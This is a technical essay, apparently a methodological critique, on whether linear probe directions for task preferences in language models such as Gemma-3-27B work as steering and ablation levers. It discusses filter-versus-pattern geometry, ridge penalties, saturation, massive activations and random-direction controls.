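The conditions on preferences and on changing evaluations both test prediction, though a probe that reads only the task would find it much harder to track a change in evaluation. The steering condition tests sufficiency, and the random-direction control adds some evidence of specificity. None of the conditions tests necessity, and removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices. This is compatible with Gilg and colleagues' claim that such a direction exists, since they do not claim it is the only one.

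The definition also omits mediation, which the philosophical idea behind it seems to require. On many philosophical views, a desire is an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, perhaps with some further functional properties. Gilg and colleagues are interested in such representations partly because several theories treat them as necessary, though not sufficient, for a being to matter morally. They describe these representations as "causally upstream of choice". A representation that affected behaviour only when an experimenter altered it would not be upstream of the model's ordinary choices.

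The three conditions make it more plausible that the reading mediates the prompt's effect on the choice, since changing the prompt changes the reading and changing the reading changes the choice. But a prompt may change the reading much less than the experimenter does, or other activations may influence the choice more. One way to test the whole chain is to record the reading on a prompt that includes "You adore cheese", then set the reading to that value while the model runs on the same prompt without that sentence. The reading would then change only as much as the sentence normally changes it.

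## Why the best predictor may not be the best lever

Steering, ablation and the narrow kind of patching all act along w, the weights of a probe. Even if w predicts utility well, it can point in a different direction from the one activations move in when utility changes. Steering along w may therefore have little effect on choices, even in a model that chooses by utility.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use brain recordings to explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map of the signal would conclude that the signal is equally strong at both sensors, although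 the second doesn't pick it up at all. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter* and the true map, here (1, 0), a *pattern*. To imitate a stronger signal, an experimenter would have to add the pattern, not the filter, to the recordings.

### Weights that cancel noise

The simplest version for a language model has two classes, such as tasks it likes and tasks it dislikes. Let Δμ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within a class, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A good probe puts the class means far apart relative to the spread of scores within each class. The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximizes

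(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw),

and the solution is w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with within-class covariance Σ = [[4, 1.5], [1.5, 1]] and mean difference Δμ = (1, 0). The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1.5], [−1.5, 4]] divided by 1.75, so the probe direction w is proportional to (1, −1.5). The larger weight is on the second coordinate, even though the classes have the same mean there. The second coordinate tends to be high when the first is high by chance, so subtracting it removes some of the noise. On the first coordinate alone, the class means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 2. The probe's mean scores are also 1 apart, but their variance is 4 − 4.5 + 2.25 = 1.75, which gives a standard deviation of 1.32. The probe is therefore the better predictor, but its direction is about 56 degrees from the mean difference (cosine 1/√3.25, or 0.55).

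Multiplying the weights by the covariance undoes the correction and gives Σw = (4 − 2.25, 1.5 − 1.5) = (1.75, 0), which points along Δμ again. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for any linear probe, multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern for the probe's score, up to scale. Each entry of this pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the score. They use the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within a class, but for the Fisher discriminant this changes only the length of the result.

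### A push along each direction

Suppose the model's choice depends only on the first coordinate. A push of length 2 along Δμ raises that coordinate by 2, while a push of the same length along w adds (1.11, −1.66) and so raises it by only 1.11. To raise it by 2, the push along w would need a length of 3.6, which would also lower the second coordinate by 3, or three standard deviations. The two coordinates tend to rise together on natural inputs, so the longer push also produces an unusual combination that may disrupt later layers.

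Removing w also leaves much of the difference between the classes in place. It changes the mean difference from (1, 0) to (0.69, 0.46). The probe can no longer tell the classes apart, but the model can still use the 69% of the difference that remains in the first coordinate. This is one more reason why Gemma could keep making the same choices without its preference vector.

The comparison reverses if later layers combine the coordinates as the probe does, subtracting 1.5 times the second from the first. A push along w then changes the result as much as any push of that length can, while an equally long push along Δμ changes it only 55% as much. The algebra shows that the two directions can differ, but which one is the better lever depends on how later layers use the activations, and researchers have to determine that by experiment.

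### The equivalent for utilities

Fitted utilities take many values, so there are no two classes to subtract. The counterpart of the mean difference is the covariance between activations and utility,

Cov(h, u) = average over tasks of (h − h̄)(u − ū),

where h̄ and ū are the averages of the activations and the utilities. Tasks far above or below the average utility count most, and if there were only two utility values, the result would be a multiple of Δμ. Ordinary least squares gives the weights Σₕ⁻¹Cov(h, u), where Σₕ is the covariance of the activations over all tasks. Multiplying by Σₕ therefore recovers Cov(h, u) exactly, as Haufe and colleagues note. For ridge regression with penalty λ,

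w = (Σₕ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, u), so Σₕw = Cov(h, u) − λw,

where I is the identity matrix. Here the product Σₕw is the covariance of the activations with the utilities the probe predicts, and adding λw back gives the covariance with the fitted utilities. An experimenter can also compute Cov(h, u) directly, without fitting a probe.

The penalty λ determines where w lies between the two kinds of direction. When λ is very large, w points almost exactly along Cov(h, u), and as λ shrinks, the weights do more to cancel noise. Gilg and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on λ, with values of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544 giving correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 on their validation tasks. Probes with nearly equal accuracy can point in noticeably different directions, so accuracy is a poor guide to which would steer best.

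For the same reason, a low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that they track different things. If the off-diagonal entries of Σ in the example were −1.5 instead of 1.5, the weights would be (1, 1.5). Their cosine with the original weights would be −0.38, even though the mean difference is the same. Gilg and colleagues make a similar point about probes they fitted separately to seven personas. The probes' weights had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet probes fitted to one persona partly predicted the utilities of others.

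### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the mean difference. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two concepts: whether an answer to a question is true, and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. Their directions have the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

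where λ again sets how far the direction departs from the mean difference. This happens to be the direction that ridge regression gives when the target is a yes-or-no label, so the experiment is close to asking how the ridge penalty affects steering.

They scored each direction as a probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. For steering, they measured how much pushing the model along it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one, or the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible". A longer push usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

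In all three models, the best probes ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, at a λ close to the average variance per dimension. Pushing along the probe direction at that λ changed truthfulness only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the mean difference. Poor alignment between the two directions explains much of the shortfall. Across the two concepts, the probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. If only the component along the mean difference mattered, pushing along the probe direction would have had 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. The measured effect was smaller than predicted in Llama and Qwen, and larger in Gemma.

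A good lever can also be a poor predictor. In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness ranked only 60% of pairs correctly (chance is 50%), but steering along it clearly favoured true answers.

The results for sentiment depend more on the set-up. In the first runs, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. The probe's input in those runs was up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24, followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both probing and steering, the direction at the same λ as before had 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models.

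They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best lay closer to the mean difference than those that predicted best. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In four of the 59, the range of directions that steered best partly overlapped the range that predicted best. This is good evidence that the best directions for predicting and steering generally differ, but it doesn't show that the mean difference steers best, since the best position between the two ends varied with the layer and the concept. The study also measured only shifts in the likelihood of words and answers, which need not change what a model picks.

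The gap was wider in a comparison on a much larger model. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-70B perfectly separated the activations for headings that introduce code from those for headings that introduce reasoning. The researchers wanted to suppress the model's use of tools on mathematics problems. Average tool use was 1.235 when they shifted activations along the probe's weights and 0.235 when they shifted them by the same distance along the difference between the two groups' means.

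### Conflicting instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to choosing between two options. A system prompt, which normally comes from the developer, might call for an answer in JSON while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of such conflicts. With both outcomes weighted equally, a probe applied just before the reply was 97% accurate at predicting which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts was 80% accurate.

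That probe had almost no penalty, so it was close to a pure Fisher discriminant. The plain mean difference reached 81%, and the average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.02. Two directions can therefore be nearly at right angles and still both carry information about the outcome.

The researchers ran the steering tests on four conflicts at layer 12, where the discriminant again separated the outcomes best. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent replies. Steering along the discriminant raised this rate only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The researchers also fitted a separate logistic-regression probe to each conflict and averaged the weights. Steering along that average raised compliance to 53.0%.

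This is a reason not to choose a direction by how well it separates cases, but it doesn't show that the mean difference is a better lever, because the researchers did not steer with it. Their best lever was the average of four probes' weights. At a strength where the average reached 39.5%, the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. Each probe may contain corrections for noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging may cancel some of these while keeping what the probes share. Even the average had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of conflict and side.

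### When steering fails

A failed steering test with probe weights therefore does not show that utility has no effect on a model's choices. Steering may move the activations mostly along coordinates that help the probe cancel noise but do not affect the choice. It is therefore still unclear why Gilg and colleagues could not steer Qwen along its probe direction. When a result is weak, as it was for the pain–pleasure axis in Gemma-2-9B, how the researchers built the direction also needs to be checked.

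Trying a different direction does not always help. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors by medical language models. Probe weights and mean differences classified the errors about equally well despite their different geometry, but steering did not correct the errors, even when the researchers combined both kinds of direction in a space of up to five dimensions. In such cases, adding a fixed vector may be the wrong method, or the model may not use the information these directions capture.

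*ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, includes as a control a direction optimized directly for its steering effect. If even this direction fails to steer the model, the problem is probably not how the researchers derived the other directions. Success is less informative, because an optimized direction may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Gilg and colleagues steered along ridge weights for utilities, but did not compare them with Cov(h, u) or test whether their results hold with other probing methods. It is unclear whether anyone else has made the comparison. The Gemma results show that steering along ridge weights can effectively change choices between tasks, but steering along Cov(h, u) might achieve the same shift with a smaller push, or work on Qwen, where ridge weights failed.

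The comparison would need little new data, since the activations and fitted utilities already exist. However, Gilg and colleagues fit their probe at the end-of-turn token but steer over a task's own tokens, and activations may vary with utility in different directions at these two positions. A fair test would therefore also compute Cov(h, u) at the task's tokens and compare all the directions with side effects held equal.

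## Adding the direction: does choice shift as the utilities predict?

Steering with a probe's weights shifts Gemma-3-27B's choices substantially, although such weights may be poor steering directions in general. At layer 23, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector over one task's tokens and subtracted it over the other's. They ran 150 task pairs in both orders, with each task in turn as the steered task, the one that has the vector added when the strength c is positive.

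The model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99% of the time at c = +0.06. These figures leave out replies in which it chose neither task, but refusals stayed near their usual rate. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

The two ends of this range are one result, because steering Task A at +0.06 pushes A up and B down, which is also what steering Task B at −0.06 does. If the model picks A 99% of the time, it must pick B the other 1%. Gemma almost always picked whichever task got the positive push. This held for pairs of benign tasks, pairs of harmful tasks and mixed pairs, even though Gemma normally avoids the harmful task in a mixed pair.

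### Choosing the layer and the strength

Gilg and colleagues chose L23 after a sweep on 50 pairs, in which they steered each of 20 layers along the direction of a probe fitted at that layer. They drew the 150 pairs separately, but from the same 1,000 test tasks. Two pairs appear in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contain a task from the sweep. The overlap is too small to produce an effect of this size.

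The range of strengths is more exploratory. The sweep stopped at 0.05, and the researchers adopted 0.06 as the endpoint after looking at the results on the 150 pairs. Another language model judged whether the replies were coherent, and the share that passed fell to about 90% at a strength of 0.10. The step from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the result little, though, since the researchers report a swing of 0.94 for Gemma at 0.05 in a comparison with Qwen.

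The choice of layer matters much more. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, steering shifted choices by at most about 17 percentage points. Random directions averaged −0.8 points, so the effect was real, but the post called it weak. The experiment used 300 pairs on which Gemma was undecided, choosing each task between 20% and 80% of the time. Undecided pairs should be the easiest to shift, so their selection can't explain the weaker result. The most likely explanation is that the post took its direction from a probe at layer 31, whereas in the later sweep the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26.

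### Steering one task

When Gilg and colleagues pushed only one task in each pair, the swing fell to 0.498. It was nearly the same for all three kinds of pair, but positive and negative pushes had effects of similar size only when at least one task was harmful. When both were benign, a strong enough negative push made the model always choose the other task, while a positive push gave only a small boost and left the choice near 50%.

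In an earlier sample, made up mostly of benign pairs, suppressing a task was generally two to three times as effective as promoting it. In the balanced sample, this asymmetry appeared only in benign pairs. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the effect of promotion saturates because Gemma already assigns high utility to most ordinary requests.

### What fitted utilities predict

Steering could change choices without acting anything like a change in utility. If it does act like one, the fitted model makes definite predictions. Let d be the utility of the steered task minus that of the other, and use the simplified form in which the model chooses the steered task with probability Φ(d). Suppose a push of strength c adds kc to a task's utility, where k is a constant. Then

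- steering one task gives Φ(d + kc);
- steering both in opposite directions gives Φ(d + 2kc).

Steering should shift choices most in pairs with close utilities. If it changes the utility difference d by 1 in either direction, a tied pair goes from Φ(−1) to Φ(1), or from 16% to 84%. A pair with d = 2 goes only from Φ(1) to Φ(3), or from 84% to 99.9%. This prediction is hard to check at a strength of 0.06, where every kind of pair is near its limit. At lower strengths, mixed pairs should respond less than pairs of similar tasks.

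The formulas also imply that steering one task should produce half the shift of steering both, measured in the argument of Φ. Gilg and colleagues don't test this, but their published figures make it possible. Steering both tasks raises the choice probability to at most 0.99, which is Φ(2.33). Half of 2.33 is about 1.16, and Φ(1.16) = 0.88. Steering one task should therefore move the choice probability from about 0.12 to 0.88, a swing of 0.76, but the observed swing was 0.498.

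The same calculation works for the evil persona, for which Gilg and colleagues give both ends of the one-task range. They tested this persona with its prompt in the same message as the tasks and again with it in an earlier message.

| Setting | Both tasks steered | Predicted for one task | Observed for one task | Predicted swing | Observed swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.12 to 0.88 | not given | 0.76 | 0.50 |
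| Evil persona | 0.059 to 0.941 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.257 to 0.719 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Evil persona, earlier message | 0.099 to 0.901 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.314 to 0.676 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

One-task steering falls short each time. On the scale inside Φ, it produces between 29% and 39% of the shift from steering both tasks, instead of 50%. (The 29% assumes that the unpublished ends of the first range lie evenly around 0.5.)

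The size of the gap with no persona is uncertain, because small errors in a figure near 0.99 change the prediction a lot. If the true figure were 0.98, the predicted swing would be 0.70. If the 0.498 was measured at a strength of 0.05, where steering both tasks produced a swing of about 0.94, the prediction drops to 0.65. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one worsens the fit by raising the prediction to 0.82. None of these changes brings the prediction down to 0.5.

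### Pooling and saturation

The effect could still be simply additive in every pair, because the published figures are averages over many pairs with different values of d. However, if d is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ², the average of Φ(d + s) over all pairs is Φ(s/√(1 + τ²)). This is the same curve stretched horizontally, so the half-shift rule still holds.

The rule fails if most pairs are far apart. In an invented example, the two tasks in every pair differ by 2. Each task is steered in turn, so d is 2 half the time and −2 the other half. To raise the average choice probability to 0.99, steering both tasks must shift d by about 4.05. Half that shift, 2.03, raises the probability to nearly 1 for the favoured task but only to Φ(0.03) = 0.51 for the other. The average is about 0.755, so the one-task swing is 0.51. An additive effect can therefore produce almost exactly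 the observed figure.

Something like this may well happen in the mixed pairs, where the utilities lie far apart, but it can't explain the benign pairs. Under the additive model, pushing one task up by c changes d exactly as pushing the other down by c does. The rates of choosing the steered task at +c and −c, averaged over both tasks in each pair, must therefore add up to 1, whatever the utilities are. They add up to 0.98 with the evil persona, but to only a little over 0.5 for benign pairs with no persona.

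Saturation fits the benign pairs better. On this explanation, a positive push adds nothing because the task is already near the top of some internal scale, while a negative push works in full. Suppressing one task should then be as effective as steering both, and the one-task range should run from 0.01 to about 0.5, a swing of 0.49. Saturation also predicts that a positive push will help more if the model values benign tasks less to begin with. Under the evil persona, a positive push raised the choice of one benign task over another to above 0.7.

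The model might instead use the direction mainly to reject bad options and choose between acceptable ones on other grounds, which would produce the same result. Pushing an acceptable task up along the direction would then have little effect, while pushing it down would get it rejected. Under either mechanism, the push does not simply add to the fitted utility, which has no upper limit and still ranks benign tasks against each other.

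Neither saturation nor pooling obviously explains why the swing is as low as 0.5 for pairs of harmful tasks. Choices within these pairs should have room to shift in both directions, and the tasks' utilities are probably closer together than those in mixed pairs.

### How baseline and strength shape the curve

Other steering experiments give some support to the additive model, at least for moderate pushes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. They varied the baseline by putting up to 128 earlier answers in character into the prompt, and they also steered the model towards the character. Their model of the result is

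log-odds of answering in character = am + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of earlier answers, and the other letters are fitted constants. The examples set the starting point, as a difference in utility would, and steering adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts.

They fitted the constants at some strengths and predicted the answers at others. Across five sets of statements, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The in-character answer was Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a push towards one word would not have produced this result. But the equation describes averages over many questions and could hide differences between individual questions, as pooling can in Gemma. It also holds only within a limited range of strengths.

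Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, looked at what happens beyond that range in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The log-odds of a completion that expresses the target concept rose in a straight line for small pushes, then bent and flattened. They describe the curve as

log-odds = (αm + β) D(m) + b,

where β comes from the unsteered activation and D(m) measures how well later layers can still process the altered one. D is close to 1 for small pushes and falls as the push takes activations out of their usual region. Since D multiplies both terms, a very large push weakens the model's original leaning as well as the effect of steering.

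The formula fits the measured curves closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But it has nine adjustable constants for each curve, so a close fit is not strong evidence for the explanation behind the formula. Xu and colleagues also measured "utility", their term for the ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer, which is unrelated to fitted utility. It was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions.

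*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) mathematically derives a similar S-shaped curve for the target concept as a whole in a simplified model, but the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls. A similar effect may explain the peak at 0.03 in the earlier post on Gemma, where stronger pushes shifted choices less.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt as the strength grows without limit, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size and the added vector eventually dominates everything else. Their proof assumes that every token is steered, whereas Gilg and colleagues steered only the tokens of the tasks. In their setup, an enormous push would leave the instructions readable but make one task's tokens all look like +w and the other's like −w. The model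 could then choose by the sign of the push without representing much else about the tasks. Gemma is far from this limit at a strength of 0.06, but the possibility makes a moderate effect from a small push more impressive than total control from a large one.

Steering can also change how strong a model's preferences are without favouring either option. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "men and women", which people usually say in one order. They fitted a probe on Qwen3-4B to predict how far the more common order's share of actual usage is from 50%. Steering along the probe's direction weakened the model's preferences, making unlikely orders more probable and likely ones less so.

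This was most visible under strong positive steering, which should have strengthened preferences if the direction controlled their strength. Negative steering also weakened the preference for "men and women". If steering weakens preferences in both directions, it may be disrupting the model. Gemma's result can't come from such flattening, because an indifferent model would pick the steered task half the time, not 99%.

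Yang and colleagues also found that steering had little visible effect in Japanese and Chinese, where many of the unsteered probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Near those limits, a small change in probability can correspond to a large change in log-odds. Converting to log-odds, or to the scale inside Φ, removes the ceiling but makes the estimates noisy. With 600 responses, a difference of three responses raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.995 and the estimated shift on the Φ scale from 2.33 to 2.58.

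### Natural and unnatural doses

A researcher can check whether a dose is natural by expressing it in standard deviations of the readings along w. If a typical residual stream vector has length N and the readings have standard deviation σ, a push of strength c equals cN/σ standard deviations.

A rough calculation shows why 0.06 could be a large dose. If activations varied equally in all 5,376 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, σ would be at most N/√5,376, or about 0.014N. A push of 0.06N would then be at least 4.4 standard deviations, upwards for one task and downwards for the other. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the true figure for the preference vector could be quite different and has to be measured.

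The measurement should use averages over each task's tokens, because steering moves all of those tokens together, while readings may vary a good deal from word to word. If single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the average over a 50-token task has a standard deviation of 10/√50, or about 1.4. A push of 5 on every token is then half a standard deviation for a single token but 3.5 standard deviations for the task's average.

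Gemma's behaviour suggests that the strongest steering effects exceed the natural differences in utility between tasks. If Gemma prefers a benign task to a harmful one 99% of the time, the gap in utility is 2.33. If steering is additive, it must change the difference by 4.65, twice the original gap, to make Gemma choose the harmful task 99% of the time.

Some steering methods already account for the natural spread of activations. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a standard approach that steers individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The approach multiplies each push by the standard deviation of that head's activations, which makes a single strength setting more comparable across heads.

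A push of natural size can still produce unnatural activations if the natural ones lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations that represent a model's belief about the mean of a distribution, for means between 300 and 700, and found that they formed a curved path. Steering in a straight line from one part of the path to another led to predictions well outside the intended family of distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a similar method, moving along a surface fitted to natural activations. Nobody seems to have checked whether Gemma's activations for tasks of increasing utility lie along a straight line or a curve.

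### Testing the size of the shift directly

No published study seems to test, pair by pair, whether steering changes choices by the amount that fitted utilities predict. The closest is *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which had models play lottery and ultimatum games. The researchers picked a target switching point, the offer at which a player changes its choice, and searched for the steering strength that would produce it, first on a coarse grid and then by repeatedly halving the interval.

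This search puts steering strength on a meaningful scale by showing how much steering is needed to offset a given change in the offer. But it doesn't test a prediction, because it can succeed whenever the switching point changes steadily with strength, whatever the shape of the relation.

The probe on Gemma would allow a stricter test. A push of length cN along w raises the probe's predicted utility by cN‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This fixes the constant k at N‖w‖ before any steering. A push that raises a task's predicted utility by 1 should make the model choose that task as often as it would choose an otherwise similar task with one more unit of utility. Here too, a fair test would need a probe fitted at the tokens the researcher steers.

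A weaker test requires no assumptions about units or the shape of the curve. If steering is additive, pushing one task with strength c has the same effect in every pair as pushing both with strength c/2. The average curve for one-task steering should then be the two-task curve stretched to twice its width. For example, steering one task at 0.06 should match steering both at 0.03. Pooling pairs doesn't distort this comparison if both curves come from the same pairs.

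Comparing the whole curves matters because a ratio of effects at one strength can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in models working as agents. In all five scorable cases, steering had a larger effect on the agent than in chat at some strengths and a smaller one at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. A ratio at a single strength can't show whether a model needs a larger push or responds less however large the push is.

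Pinto also found that the estimated distance between the two curves varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of curve he fitted, which is another reason to prefer the stretching test to the calculation from 0.99. Benign pairs already fail the stretching test, because their one-task curve is asymmetric and the two-task curve is symmetric by construction. For pairs with a harmful task, the test would show whether the missing part of the swing comes from averaging over unequal pairs or from a push that does not add to utility.

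## Removing the direction: can the model still choose?

Removing the preference vector at L23 barely changes which task Gemma-3-27B picks, even though adding it at the same layer gives an experimenter almost complete control over the choice. Gilg and colleagues projected the vector out of the residual stream at every token, at one layer or several, and had the model choose between the same tasks again. They sampled each choice three times and compared the most common answer with the unaltered model's. The answers matched for 98% to 99% of task pairs at every layer they tested, including L23.

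In a control test, removing five random directions at the same layers lowered agreement to between roughly 75% and 96%. Removing the direction that predicts Gemma's choices therefore changed those choices less than removing a random direction did.

The agreement score can miss a partial effect. Suppose Gemma normally picks Task A over Task B 99.9% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 3.1. If the removal halved that gap, Gemma would pick A about 94% of the time, and A would still win at least two of three samples 99% of the time. Close pairs would be more sensitive, but the test probably included few of them. Two independent sets of three samples from a tied pair agree on the winner only half the time even if nothing has changed, so many ties would have pulled agreement well below 98%. Reusing the same random seeds could have hidden some of that disagreement. Refitting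 the utilities with the direction removed would show whether the gaps had shrunk.

### Redundancy, small doses and compensation

Gilg and colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation, meaning that enough other directions contribute to the choice for the model to do without this one. They also mention a weaker explanation, that removing any single dimension out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. Their control counts against this, because each random direction was also a single dimension.

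A narrower version fits the results. Removal takes away only the natural differences between tasks along w, whereas steering at a strength of 0.06 may add a difference several times as large. If the natural differences are only a small part of what later layers respond to, removing them will rarely change a choice.

The way a researcher fits the probe can also produce a w with little variance to remove. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting and then convert the weights back. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that this gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary, so activations may vary no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the direction's average squared reading is less than three times that of a random direction. The random directions in the Gemma test matched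 w in length and in the layers used, but not in variance.

Later layers might also compensate for the removed direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another changed its output to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot.

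Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in the model reacts to the loss. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they take on a matching statement of the opposite kind. Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, meaning that they already oppose the signal in the unaltered model. Weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which can look like repair.

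Compensation alone does not explain Gemma's result well. In the true-or-false task, giving the key neurons their opposite values still cut the total effect on the verdict by 53% to 57%, even with the counterweights included. If repair were as patchy as Rushing and Nanda describe, more than 1% or 2% of choices should also have changed. The comparison is loose, though, because Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons in a single task with a one-word answer.

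### The random-direction puzzle

Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction can disrupt some of the directions the model is using. This is hard to accept without some further explanation, because a random direction barely overlaps any feature the model relies on. Removing one takes away about 1.4% of the length of an evenly spread vector and almost none of any particular signal. Steering along random directions had no effect, even though it changed the activations by about four times as much.

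The two random-direction results can both be true. The steering score measures the net shift towards or away from the steered task, so steering along a random direction that flipped equal numbers of choices each way would score zero, while the agreement score would count every flip. Steering also changed only the tasks' own tokens, while the removal changed every token, including the first.

In other studies, removing a random direction does little harm. Across 472 combinations of a concept and a model, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that it weakened the internal separation between examples with and without the concept by only about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Removing the concept's own direction weakened the separation by 66% on average, excluding cases where it did not weaken it at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested behaviour on two sets of 50 prompts.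 A response pattern that the paper calls derailing occurred 21 and 23 times with nothing removed, 19 and 23 times with a random direction removed, and 9 and 5 times with the fitted direction removed. However, removing a random direction did change the wording of most replies.

One possible explanation for Gemma's result involves a few enormous coordinates in its activation vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared 27 models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B had the largest value, 696,320, in a vector whose median entry was 31.2.

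Suppose one coordinate has the value M = 696,320 and we remove a random unit direction r. Then r·h is about M/√5,376, or 9,500, almost all of it from that one coordinate. Removing the direction subtracts 9,500 times r, which shifts each of the other coordinates by about 9,500/√5,376, or 130, four times the median entry. The removal therefore spreads a small share of the large value across the other coordinates, and that share is larger than most of their original values.

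Regularising the probe could prevent the removal of w from disturbing massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that these values sit mostly at one token position and hardly change between inputs. A coordinate that never changes can't help predict utility, so the ridge penalty pushes its weight towards zero, and removing w then leaves the huge value unchanged. However, Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe at the end-of-turn token, so the same coordinates would have to be useless for predicting utility there too. That is plausible, because *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the same coordinates stand out at every position, most extremely at the first token.

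No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation on Gemma's choices, and there are reasons to doubt it. The calculation uses the largest value anywhere in the model, but Gemma's large values build up with depth and may be much smaller at L23. Even for that extreme vector, the removal changes only 1.4% of the total length, which matters only if later layers use the small coordinates. Models also differ in how much they depend on these large values. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set them to zero in smaller Gemma 3 models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

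The simplest check would be to repeat the random removals while leaving the first token alone. Better-matched controls would also help. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's, and removing them reduced small models' accuracy by at most 0.4%. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) takes them from a learned dictionary of features, because purely random directions may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the question.

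### Replacing the component with its average

Removal sets every reading along w to zero, which may be far from any natural reading. If two tasks have readings of 11 and 9, setting both to zero removes a difference of 2 by moving each reading about 10 units. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, 1 is the first task's own value, −1 is the other task's value and 0 is the midpoint, so setting the first task's reading to zero is a dose of −10.

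A gentler operation replaces each reading with the average reading m:

h → h − (w·h − m) w.

Replacing a direction's reading with its average removes the differences between tasks but keeps the usual level. This would probably change little for w, since choices survived the harsher version, but it would be more informative for the random directions. If their readings come mostly from a huge constant value, r·h is already close to its average and the replacement does almost nothing. The damage should therefore disappear, provided the experimenter computes a separate average for the first token. When Owen and colleagues replaced massive activations with their means, averaging the first token separately, perplexity hardly changed. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the same values had raised it from about 5 to almost 9,000.

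### Repeated removal

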